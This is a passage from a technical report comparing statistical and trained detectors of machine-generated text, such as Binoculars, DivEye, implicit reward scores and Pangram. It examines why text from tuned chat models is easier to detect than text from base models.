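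Zhou and colleagues also describe a case where every statistic of this kind fails. Their example is a language with two tokens, "yes" and "no". A machine produces each half the time, while people say "yes" 90% of the time. Under the machine's probabilities both tokens have a surprisal of exactly 1 bit, so every text gets the same score, even though counting the yeses would distinguish the two. Their detector, AdaDetectGPT, first applies a learned function to the log-probabilities. No such function helps when the machine's probabilities are exactly 50/50, but one does if they differ at all. AdaDetectGPT raised AUROC by 12.5% to 37% over the best alternative when the scoring model had also generated the machine text, and by up to 20% when it had not. However, it needs a collection of human texts to learn from.

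### Binoculars: a correction for odd prompts

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call their main difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "black holes" are expected in an answer to that prompt, but without the prompt the combination looks surprising, which makes the text look human.

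Binoculars estimates how surprising any continuation would be in such a context, and divides by it:

score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The numerator is the text's average surprisal under one model, the observer. The denominator is the observer's average surprisal over all possible next tokens at each position of the same text, weighted by the probabilities a second model, the performer, gives them. A low ratio means the actual words were less surprising to the observer than words generated by the performer would typically have been in the same place, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. By default, the observer is the tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct and the performer is its base model, Falcon-7B.

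The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for either human or machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies that the score's denominator was about 3.0. Because the score was well below the threshold of 0.901, Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-generated. DetectGPT classified it as human.

This correction works when both models are uncertain about the next word, but it doesn't work for every unusual prompt. If a prompt requires a specific unusual word where both models give a different word high probability, the surprisal rises sharply while the denominator stays small.

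Fast-DetectGPT can also take its alternatives from a second model. It then compares the same two quantities as Binoculars, but subtracts them instead of dividing. Unsurprisingly, the two methods often perform alike.

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Tufts and colleagues measured only 58% across seven tasks, even at a higher false positive rate of 1%, so performance on a few datasets of ordinary ChatGPT output is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

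Binoculars also gives low scores to some human text, especially text that models have memorised. The US Constitution scores 0.76, and three of eleven famous texts were classified as machine-generated. On essays by non-native English speakers, however, Binoculars was 99.67% accurate, both before and after grammar correction. In languages that the Falcon models handle poorly, it rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text. Its two models must also share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and this limits which models can be paired.

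### Variation along the text

An average discards the order and spread of the surprisals. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, try to recover that information with a detector called DivEye. They argue that people mix routine phrases with bursts of unexpected ones, while model text stays more even. As a first check, they used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo. The machine essays had lower average surprisal and lower variance, and both measures varied less from essay to essay.

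DivEye computes nine features:

- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the surprisals (skewness measures whether the distribution has a longer tail on one side, and kurtosis how heavy the tails are)
- the mean and variance of the change from each token to the next
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the change in those changes (autocorrelation measures whether neighbouring values move together).

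The weather sentence at the start of this report shows what measures of variance add to perplexity. Its surprisals were 3, 6, 4, 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1 bits, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.9. A sentence with 3 bits at every token would have the same perplexity but no variance. Sorting the values into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 leaves the mean and variance unchanged but lowers the variance of the changes between consecutive tokens from 6.6 to 0.6.

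One of the nine features, the mean change in surprisal from one token to the next, contributes almost nothing. The changes add up to the last surprisal minus the first, so in a long text their mean is always close to zero.

DivEye feeds these features to a small classifier that learns from labelled texts, so it is a trained detector built on zero-shot measurements. Basani and Chen report gains of up to 33.2% over zero-shot detectors, and up to 18.7% when they added DivEye's features to an existing detector. The second result suggests that variation in surprisal carries information that other detectors miss. This variation doesn't always help, though. In the three-token example, the variance of surprisal under the base model is nearly the same for base text (0.28) and tuned text (0.29).

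SurpMark, the detector in Chen and Khisti's *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), also uses the order of surprisals. It sorts surprisals into a few levels and records how often a text moves from each level to each other one. It then compares this table of transitions with a human reference and a machine reference, each built once from existing texts, to see which is closer.

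### The implicit reward score

All the statistics so far ask in some way whether a text is predictable. The implicit reward score asks whether tuning made it *more* predictable:

score = log(tuned probability ÷ base probability), summed over all tokens

Liu and colleagues rearrange the previous section's solution for preference training to get log(tuned ÷ base) = reward/β − log Z. For a fixed prompt Z is constant, so ranking texts by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the reward that the tuned model behaves as if it had maximised. A detector doesn't have the prompt, so they use an empty one for every text. This is an approximation, since the real Z differs between prompts. If several rounds of preference training separate the two models, the log ratios for each round add up to the overall log ratio, so the detector needs only the first and last models.

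In the three-token example with the reward on C, tuning raised the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.65, so each C scores +1.70 bits, while each A or B scores −1.19 bits. Tuned text is 65% C and averages about +0.68 bits per token, while base text is 20% C and averages about −0.61. The score therefore separates the two even though tuned text has higher surprisal under the base model.

The next table compares the statistics on this example. Values are in bits per token, except for Binoculars, which is a ratio of averages. The Fast-DetectGPT value omits the usual division by the standard deviation.

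| Statistic | Scoring model | Tuned text | Base text | Ranks tuned text as more machine-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average surprisal | base | 1.95 | 1.49 | no |
| Average log-rank | base | 1.16 | 0.62 | no |
| Fast-DetectGPT | base | −0.47 | 0 | no |
| Average surprisal | tuned | 1.27 | 2.10 | yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | tuned | 0 | −0.83 | yes |
| Binoculars | both | 0.61 | 1.00 | yes |
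| Implicit reward | both | +0.68 | −0.61 | yes |

Real detectors rarely have access to the tuned and base versions of the model that wrote the text, so the last four rows of the example look better than they would in practice. The example still shows that the choice of scoring model can matter more than the choice of formula.

On DetectRL, Liu and colleagues ran the implicit reward score and Binoculars with the same pairs of models. All figures are out of 100.

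| Test | Llama-3.2-1B pair: implicit reward | Llama-3.2-1B pair: Binoculars | Gemma-2-2B pair: implicit reward | Gemma-2-2B pair: Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several subject areas (AUROC) | 98.0 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.9 |
| Several writing models (AUROC) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 80.4 |
| Disguised machine text (AUROC) | 97.2 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 |
| Human text after machine rewriting (AUROC) | 94.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 93.3 |
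| Threshold from texts of another length (F1) | 82.8 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 72.4 |
| Average of all measures | 91.8 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 77.8 |

With the Llama pair, the implicit reward score was about four points better than Binoculars on average. With the Gemma pair, Binoculars was slightly better, entirely because of the tests on rewritten human text and text length.

The score is a sum over tokens, so a single threshold works poorly for texts of different lengths. Suppose human text averages +0.1 bits per token under some pair of models and machine text averages +0.3. A 600-token human text and a 200-token machine text would then both score 60 bits. Liu and colleagues found that the best threshold shifted roughly linearly with length. Dividing the score by the number of tokens would remove most of this problem.

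Rewritten human text is harder to judge. DetectRL labels it human, but a chat model polished some of the drafts. On those drafts, the implicit reward score's AUROC with the Llama pair fell to 0.85, though some of the apparent errors may be correct detections of a chat model's wording.

Liu and colleagues' average depended heavily on the choice of pair, ranging from 91.8 with the Llama-3.2-1B pair to 69.7 with the Qwen2.5-1.5B pair. Larger or newer models did not reliably do better. Some pairs may do worse because their base models already saw a lot of assistant-like text in pretraining, which would leave less of a difference for the ratio to measure.

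### Reward models and missing prompts

An explicit reward model can also serve as a detector, because alignment tuning pushes models towards text that reward models score highly, often more highly than human writing (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024). In *ReMoDetect*, an off-the-shelf reward model with 500 million parameters distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.855 for log-likelihood and 0.961 for Fast-DetectGPT.

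Averaged over stories, news and biomedical answers, however, the same approach had an AUROC of only 0.790 and caught 16.7% of GPT-4's texts at a 1% false positive rate. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the reward model further on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers to score the ChatGPT answer higher. They penalised changes to its scores on its original training data to keep it from specialising too much. They also added human texts that a model had half rewritten, and trained the reward model to score these between the human and ChatGPT texts. The final detector, ReMoDetect, had an average AUROC of 0.979 and caught 77.0% of GPT-4's texts at the same false positive rate. Most of its detection rate at that threshold thus comes from the extra training, which also means it is no longer a zero-shot detector.

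ReMoDetect also detected text from models tuned without a separate reward model. Its AUROC was between 0.917 and 0.993 on text from Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and between 0.941 and 0.992 on text from a version of OLMo that went through supervised fine-tuning only. It probably detects a general assistant style rather than the trace of one training method.

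But a reward model that predicts people's preferences well can still be poor at detecting machine-generated text. Liu and colleagues tested two reward models that do well on a standard test of preference prediction, and the models averaged only 49 and 38 out of 100 on DetectRL. Reward models are trained to compare answers to the same prompt, so their scores for texts on unrelated subjects may not be comparable. ReMoDetect scored 85.9 on DetectRL, lower than the implicit reward score did with the Llama pair.

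Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, try to make up for the missing prompt. Their detector, EchoPrompt, puts a fixed introduction before every text, which presents it as an AI assistant's answer to a user's request. It then computes

score = average of [log p(token | introduction and preceding text), tuned model − log p(token | preceding text), base model]

This is the implicit reward score, except that an introduction replaces the tuned model and an average replaces the sum. The introduction is meant to make an assistant's text more predictable, but not a person's. Bao, Ren and colleagues checked this within single base models. Under the base Llama-3.2-1B, the introduction raised the average log-probability per token of machine text by about 0.026 and lowered that of human text by about 0.045. They interpret this as a sign that machine text still depends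 on its original prompt. It could equally mean that the introduction makes assistant-like prose more probable under the scoring model, whether or not the text retains any trace of a particular prompt.

With a pair of Llama-3-8B models, EchoPrompt's average AUROC over five tests was 0.956, slightly above the implicit reward score's 0.949. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where EchoPrompt detected 81.9% of machine-generated texts and the implicit reward score detected 73.1%. On text from a mix of older or less chat-like models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, EchoPrompt's AUROC fell to 0.825, as one would expect if it detects the effects of assistant tuning.

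EchoPrompt and the implicit reward score can both perform poorly with a bad pair of scoring models. With Qwen2.5-3B, EchoPrompt's average AUROC was 0.717 and the implicit reward score's was 0.599, both lower than plain log-rank's 0.764.

### When the scoring model is not the writer

Detection is called white-box when the scoring model is also the writer, and black-box when a different model stands in for the writer. For any two models, text sampled directly from the writer's probabilities has an average surprisal under the scoring model equal to the writer's entropy plus the KL divergence, as described in the previous section.

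A mismatch between the scoring model and the model that generated the text makes machine text look more surprising, and so more human. Average surprisal still works if the scoring model predicts machine text better than human text, which is possible because it doesn't match human writers either.

Mitchell and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three writers and three scoring models, and DetectGPT did best when the same model wrote and scored the text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues measured how much worse DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT do when GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, replaces the writer as the scoring model. On the four writers other than GPT-Neo, DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.847, and Fast-DetectGPT's only from 0.987 to 0.960. On GPT-4 text, again scored by GPT-Neo, AUROC was 0.623 for DetectGPT, 0.821 for plain log-likelihood and 0.906 for Fast-DetectGPT.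 A passage at a peak of GPT-4's probability function may not be at a peak of GPT-Neo's.

A larger scoring model isn't necessarily better. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that small and partly trained models usually detected other models' text best. OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.81, while GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. It mattered little whether the scoring model was similar in size or training data to the model that wrote the text. Detection depends on the gap between the scoring model's surprisal on machine text and on human text, and a model that predicts both kinds of text well can have a smaller gap than one that predicts both badly.

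Detectors that look for signs of tuning seem to benefit when their models come from the same family as the model that wrote the text. The implicit reward score, computed with the Llama-3.2-1B pair, had an AUROC of 0.994 on text from Llama-2-70B, a much larger model from the same developer. This fits Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that what tuned models learn is partly common to all chatbots and partly specific to the family.

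Two newer methods try to reduce the mismatch. *Glimpse* (2024) lets Fast-DetectGPT score texts with a proprietary model by estimating the next-token probabilities that are unavailable to the detector. *kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts an open scoring model towards the unknown model that wrote the text, without further training. On the Mix8 benchmark, this adjustment raised Binoculars' average AUROC from 0.974 to 0.990.

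## Is tuned text easier to detect than base-model text?

Most current detectors identify tuned text more easily than base-model text, often by a wide margin. In one careful comparison, the commercial detector Pangram flagged nearly all the text from tuned models and less than a tenth of the text from their base versions. But tuning doesn't always have this effect, and the result depends largely on what the tuned model learned to imitate and which texts the detector was built to recognise.

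### One model at three stages

Xu and Zubiaga tested Llama-7B on question answering and instruction following. For question answering, they tuned the model on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where answers often include computer code. For instruction following, they used versions that another project, AlpacaFarm, had already tuned. Each test compared 100 machine texts with 100 human ones. The table gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and of GPTZero, a trained detector.

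| Task and detector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On instruction following, both detectors improved at every stage. On question answering, Fast-DetectGPT got slightly worse, while GPTZero improved after supervised fine-tuning and then lost almost all the gain. With 100 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.07. The overall rise on instruction following is far too large to be sampling error, but the changes on question answering are borderline.

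Length explains some of the rise. Supervised fine-tuning roughly tripled the average length of the answers, and RLHF increased it again. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words, and the RLHF version wrote a long paragraph. Longer texts are easier to classify even if nothing else changes. Suppose human text averages half a bit more surprisal per token than machine text, and the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits. If tokens were independent, a detector using average surprisal would have an AUROC of 0.72 on texts of 25 tokens and 0.85 on texts of 75 tokens. This increase is about as large as the improvement after supervised fine-tuning.

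Xu and Zubiaga found that both GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT worked better on longer answers. Fast-DetectGPT was less sensitive to length, so length probably explains less of its improvement.

The human texts for instruction following were also a poor match for the model's, because they were expert answers to biomedical questions, while the model responded to everyday requests. This mismatch was the same at all three stages, so it is unlikely to have produced the trend, but it makes the individual AUROC values hard to interpret.

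The difference between the two tasks may come from the tuning data. AlpacaFarm's example answers came from text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, and Xu and Zubiaga suggest that a model trained on machine-written examples picks up features that detectors recognise. On Stack Exchange, the model learned from human-written answers, and the human texts in the test came from the same source. Tuning on such answers is less likely to move a model's output away from human writing. The code in the answers and the different tuning procedures could also have contributed to the difference.

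### Continuations of the same openings

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned text while holding length and subject constant. Base and tuned versions of the same models continued the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from news articles, scientific abstracts, college essays, opinion pieces and fiction. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length, and they removed the openings before running the detectors.

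Six of the seven detectors in the study flagged tuned text more often than base text; the exception was Fast-DetectGPT. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

Anand and colleagues attribute this exception to Fast-DetectGPT's high false positive rate on human text, but that may not be the whole reason. Binoculars was less accurate than Fast-DetectGPT at distinguishing tuned from human text (81.5% versus 87.5%), yet it flagged tuned text more often than base text. Fast-DetectGPT gives higher scores to text with likely tokens, and the sampling settings in this study removed the least likely tokens from both models' output, so the detector may have been picking up an effect of sampling that base and tuned text shared.

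The base and tuned models got different prompts. The base models saw a passage of human text to continue, sometimes with a short label such as "Abstract". The tuned models got a chat instruction that described the subject and included a shorter piece of the same opening to continue. A chat instruction may itself bring out an assistant's style. To check this, Anand and colleagues gave three tuned models the same raw text as their base versions. The detection rate was still higher for the tuned models, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Tuned models write worse when continuing raw text, so this check is also imperfect, but the prompt format can't explain the large gap that remains.

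The smaller gap for Qwen might reflect what its base model learned in pretraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* points out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on the output of other language models. A base model trained on a lot of chatbot text is not a clean baseline, so comparing it with its tuned version could understate the effect of tuning.

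The human opening is another possible confound. A base model continues whatever it is given, so good human prose could lead it to write more like a person than it otherwise would. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each model only the first sentence of each of 256 human texts and 256 machine texts, then running the detectors on the continuations. The table shows the average probability of "human" that the detectors assigned to Llama-3-8B's continuations of the human openings.

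| Detector | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The gaps between base and tuned text were similar with machine-written openings and with Qwen3-8B. Continuations looked only slightly more human after human openings than after machine-written ones. The opening therefore accounts for little of the gap, at least when it is a single sentence.

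Base models also produce more broken text, such as endless repetition. Anand and colleagues filtered out broken base continuations and used another language model to choose among the rest, but they did not select tuned continuations this way. They describe the filter as making the test conservative, but it could have had the opposite effect, because some broken text is very easy to detect. In Basani and Chen's tests, DivEye flagged over 99.9% of strings of random tokens and repeated keywords. If Pangram and GPTZero also flag broken text, removing it would have lowered the base models' detection rate and widened the gap.

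The base and tuned models used the same sampling settings, so different settings can't explain the gap. However, the gap may not be as large under other settings. At a low temperature, one base model and its tuned version had almost identical branching factors, as described earlier, so the difference in surprisal could be smaller there. Developers also often recommend different settings for base and tuned models.

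Text that a detector labels human isn't necessarily well written. In a smaller comparison by Anand and colleagues, a language model judged the tuned continuation more fluent than the base one about 94% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Pangram and GPTZero did not treat the base models' lower fluency as a sign of machine generation.

### Chat and non-chat models in 2024

Older detectors showed the gap too. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 models, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The models included a chat and a non-chat model from each of three developers. Detection rates for five of the detectors are below. Two of the five are versions of RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often turn into a text classifier.

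| Detector | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | MPT, base | MPT, chat | Cohere, non-chat | Cohere, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| GPTZero | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% | 43.9% | 74.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT text | 17.7% | 69.9% | 17.8% | 53.3% | 31.3% | 49.6% |
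| RoBERTa (large) trained on GPT-2 text | 47.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 41.6% | 37.3% | 56.6% |

Across 12 detectors and three pairs of models, the chat model was easier to detect in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved MPT, and two came from detectors trained on GPT-2 text.

Length can't explain why detectors usually caught more of the chat texts than the base texts. The chat texts were shorter, which should have made them harder to detect. Mistral's chat texts averaged 288 tokens and its base texts 370, while MPT's averaged 219 and 379.

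Cohere's non-chat model, Command, already followed instructions. This may be why Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT detected its text almost as often as the chat model's. Comparing the two models is therefore better evidence of the effect of chat training than of the whole difference between a base model and a tuned one.

### Does base text resemble human text, or have detectors not learned it?

A detector might miss base-model text because base models learn to imitate human writing, which leaves few differences to detect. Or the text might have recognisable features that the detector misses because its developers trained it mainly on chat-model output. Training a detector on base-model text would not help if that text were indistinguishable from human writing.

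Basani and Chen trained a single DivEye detector on human text and text from eight versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, instruction-following models and reasoning models. They trained it on three quarters of the texts from each version and tested it on the rest. The detector was 97.33% accurate on text from the base model and made no errors on some of the tuned versions.

This shows that base text can be distinguished from human text, but it is weaker evidence that tuned text remains easier to detect after such training. The dataset had 600 texts, apparently for each version, which would leave 150 for testing. An accuracy of 97.33% would then mean four errors, and the difference between four errors and none could easily be chance.

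The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice. The detector had been trained on text from the same eight models, with the same mix of subjects and sampling settings. Some of the texts were generated at low temperatures, which make a base model's output much more predictable. The result is reported as accuracy, which doesn't show how much machine text the detector would catch at a strict false positive rate. If the human and machine texts differed in source or format, the detector could have learned that difference instead of the difference between human and machine writing.

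DivEye gave similar results on MAGE, a benchmark with text from many older models. After training on text from the base model GPT-J, it detected new GPT-J text with an AUROC of 0.97. On the same texts, the zero-shot detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.69 and 0.59. When Basani and Chen left BLOOM-7B out of the training data, DivEye still detected its text with an AUROC of 0.86, so some of what it learned from other models carried over.

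Detectors trained only on tuned text do poorly on base text. In the tests by Dugan and colleagues, the RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT text caught 66.1% of ChatGPT's output, but only 36.7% of GPT-2's and about 18% of the text from the Mistral and MPT base models. Those rates are above the 5% that guessing would catch at the same threshold, so base and tuned text probably differ from human writing in some of the same ways. Likewise, the large RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text did poorly on tuned text, catching 96.3% of GPT-2's output but only 33.8% of GPT-4's.

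Detectors trained on one model's text transferred better between chat models than between base models. The detector trained on ChatGPT text caught about 70% of the text from the Mistral and Llama 2 chat models, slightly more than it caught from ChatGPT itself, but only 30% of the text from GPT-4. The large detector trained on GPT-2 text caught 96.3% of GPT-2's text but only about half of the text from the Mistral and MPT base models. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than those models, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that tuned models from different developers share a style. A detector can learn that style from a few chat models and recognise it in others, whereas base models may have fewer features in common.

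A lack of training data doesn't fully explain why detectors miss base text, because Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT learn from no labelled texts and still caught far less of Mistral's base text than of its chat text. Some evidence also suggests that base text becomes harder to detect as it gets closer to human writing. According to *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flags some text from smaller base models and very little from the largest. Larger base models usually predict human text better, so their own text should resemble it more closely.

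Base-model text also shares more exact passages with a large text collection than tuned text does, which puts it closer to ordinary human writing on a measure that involves no detector. In the news continuations that Anand and colleagues compared, shared passages of at least ten words covered 55% of the words in the human texts, 25% in the base models' texts and 12% in the tuned models' texts. The collection may contain some of the human articles, which would inflate the human figure, so the comparison between base and tuned text is more reliable. The researchers also linked part of the tuned style to a single direction in the models' internal activations.

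Both explanations seem partly right. Even a small difference between base and human text adds up over many tokens. Under the same assumptions as in the length example, a difference of 0.1 bits per token gives average surprisal an AUROC of only 0.66 on 300-token texts, while a difference of 0.5 bits gives 0.98. Tuning could increase the difference enough for a simple statistic to work. To find the smaller difference in base text, a detector would need longer texts or features learned from base models.

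### Why early zero-shot detectors worked on base models

In the previous section's tests, DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT did very well on text from five base models, but the same model generated and scored the text, which made a large difference. Dugan and colleagues computed the average perplexity of the texts in the RAID benchmark under GPT-2 XL, which also generated the benchmark's GPT-2 texts, and under the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

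| Writer | Perplexity under GPT-2 XL | Perplexity under LLaMA 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 21.2 | 9.09 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.10 | 8.33 |
| Mistral, base | 17.9 | 7.74 |
| Mistral, chat | 10.3 | 4.31 |
| MPT, base | 66.9 | 14.0 |
| MPT, chat | 56.3 | 7.06 |

Text from GPT-2 XL is far more predictable than human text when GPT-2 XL scores both. When LLaMA scores them, the two are almost equally predictable, so average surprisal under LLaMA would hardly separate them. By contrast, text from Mistral's chat model has about half the perplexity of human text under both scoring models, although neither model generated it.

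The weakness of early models also made their text easier to detect. A small model predicts human text less well than its own samples. A perfect base model would predict both equally well, but GPT-2 was far from perfect. Half of the GPT-2 texts in RAID were also generated by always choosing the highest-scoring token, which made them more predictable than ordinary samples.

Text from the base MPT model was more surprising than human text under both scoring models, so a detector that treats low surprisal as a sign of machine text would rank it as more human than real human writing. Half of the MPT texts used a repetition penalty, which may explain much of this. Low detection rates for such text are weak evidence that MPT imitates people well.

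In the early tests, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.989 across five base models, including GPT-J, when each model scored its own text. Basani and Chen measured 0.59 on GPT-J text from MAGE. The subjects and human texts also differed, so the choice of scoring model can't explain the whole gap. But a detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, and tuning makes this matter less because it makes text predictable to many models. In RAID, Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's text and 91.9% of GPT-4's without using either model, but only 68.9% of GPT-2's.

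## Do trained detectors depend on low surprisal too?

Trained detectors depend partly on low surprisal. They don't have to compute it, and tuned models use distinctive grammar and vocabulary that identifies their text without it. But on text from an unfamiliar model, some trained detectors seem to rely instead on something close to predictability, and then they also flag predictable human writing as machine-generated.

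### How developers build a trained detector

Many trained detectors start from a small pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which turns a text into a vector h, a list of several hundred numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(machine) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w, b and usually the language model's own weights until machine texts score close to 1 and human texts close to 0. This procedure does not favour predictability over other cues. In the yes/no language described earlier, for example, a trained detector could learn to count the yeses.

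The network can also learn accidental differences between the human and machine texts, such as subject or format. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company tries to prevent this. For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length, and a filter removes giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

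Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per genre, because the network already classified most of them correctly and learned little from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained detector on millions of human documents from 2021 or earlier, collected texts it wrongly flagged, generated a machine counterpart for each, and trained again. By the company's own figures, the false positive rate on other human texts fell from 2.29% to 0.02% after several rounds.

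Emi and Spero avoid perplexity because it fails on human texts that language models have memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, and because weaker models give poor estimates of a stronger model's probabilities. The network may still depend on perplexity without receiving it as an input, because a language model's vector can contain information about how predictable a text is.

Trained detectors can be almost perfect on familiar material and much less accurate elsewhere. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained a separate detector for every combination of seven models, four kinds of text and six prompting styles. Accuracy dropped substantially on prompts, models or kinds of text that a detector had not seen. In some settings, accuracy closely tracked changes in features such as passive voice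 or the share of short sentences, but no feature explained every setting. With 80 features and as few as 16 accuracy figures per comparison, some of the strong correlations could be due to chance.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Grammar alone can identify much tuned text. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models about 500 words of each human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts included academic papers, news, fiction and speech transcripts. The researchers counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in each continuation and in the human author's own next 500 words. The table shows some of these features for GPT-4o.

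| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she closed the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "development" for "develop" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "fresh and bright" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | about half |

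The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed much more. Larger models were generally no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

Using only the 66 counts, a classifier picked the right source out of seven (people and the six models) for 66% of texts, compared with 14% for guessing. It mistook 4.2% of machine texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for machine ones. Grammar is therefore strong evidence of a text's source, but this classifier would falsely accuse far too many people in practice. Classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than chance on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, while those trained on text from tuned models still beat chance. This fits the earlier evidence that tuned models share a style.

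GPT-4o's vocabulary also differs from people's. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as they did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Rare words like these often have high surprisal under a base model, like the unlikely token C that tuning rewards in the three-token example. A detector that uses plain surprisal may therefore treat "tapestry" as a sign of a human writer, but a trained detector can learn that it suggests a chatbot.

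Preference training may be one source of such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors did.

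Juzek and Ward tested whether raters reward these overused words by showing people pairs of machine-written abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. Most participants lived in African countries, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

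A preference this small could still matter, because preference training can amplify it. In the usual model of preference data, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 give a difference of 0.096. With β = 0.1 in the earlier formula, the favoured text's odds rise by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6.

That is still far from the more than 80-fold rise in "nuanced". Raters also chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that raters disliked texts with "delve" too. Raters may have learned to recognise these words as chatbot vocabulary. Other parts of tuning, including imitation of example answers, could also have made the words more common, and comparing a base model with its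 fully tuned version can't separate these causes.

Experienced readers rely on similar cues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often write with chatbots judged 300 nonfiction articles, half of them machine-written. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The cue they mentioned most often was overused vocabulary, followed by formulaic structure and a lack of originality.

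The majority vote caught 29 of 30 articles written by OpenAI's o1-pro with no attempt at disguise, and Pangram caught all 30. Binoculars at its strict threshold caught only 3, although it had caught 29 of 30 articles by GPT-4o. Sampling may explain part of that drop, because the researchers set GPT-4o to always choose its most probable token but used the ordinary ChatGPT interface for o1-pro. Either way, Pangram could still detect o1-pro's text when most of the signal that Binoculars uses was gone.

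### One direction in a model's activations

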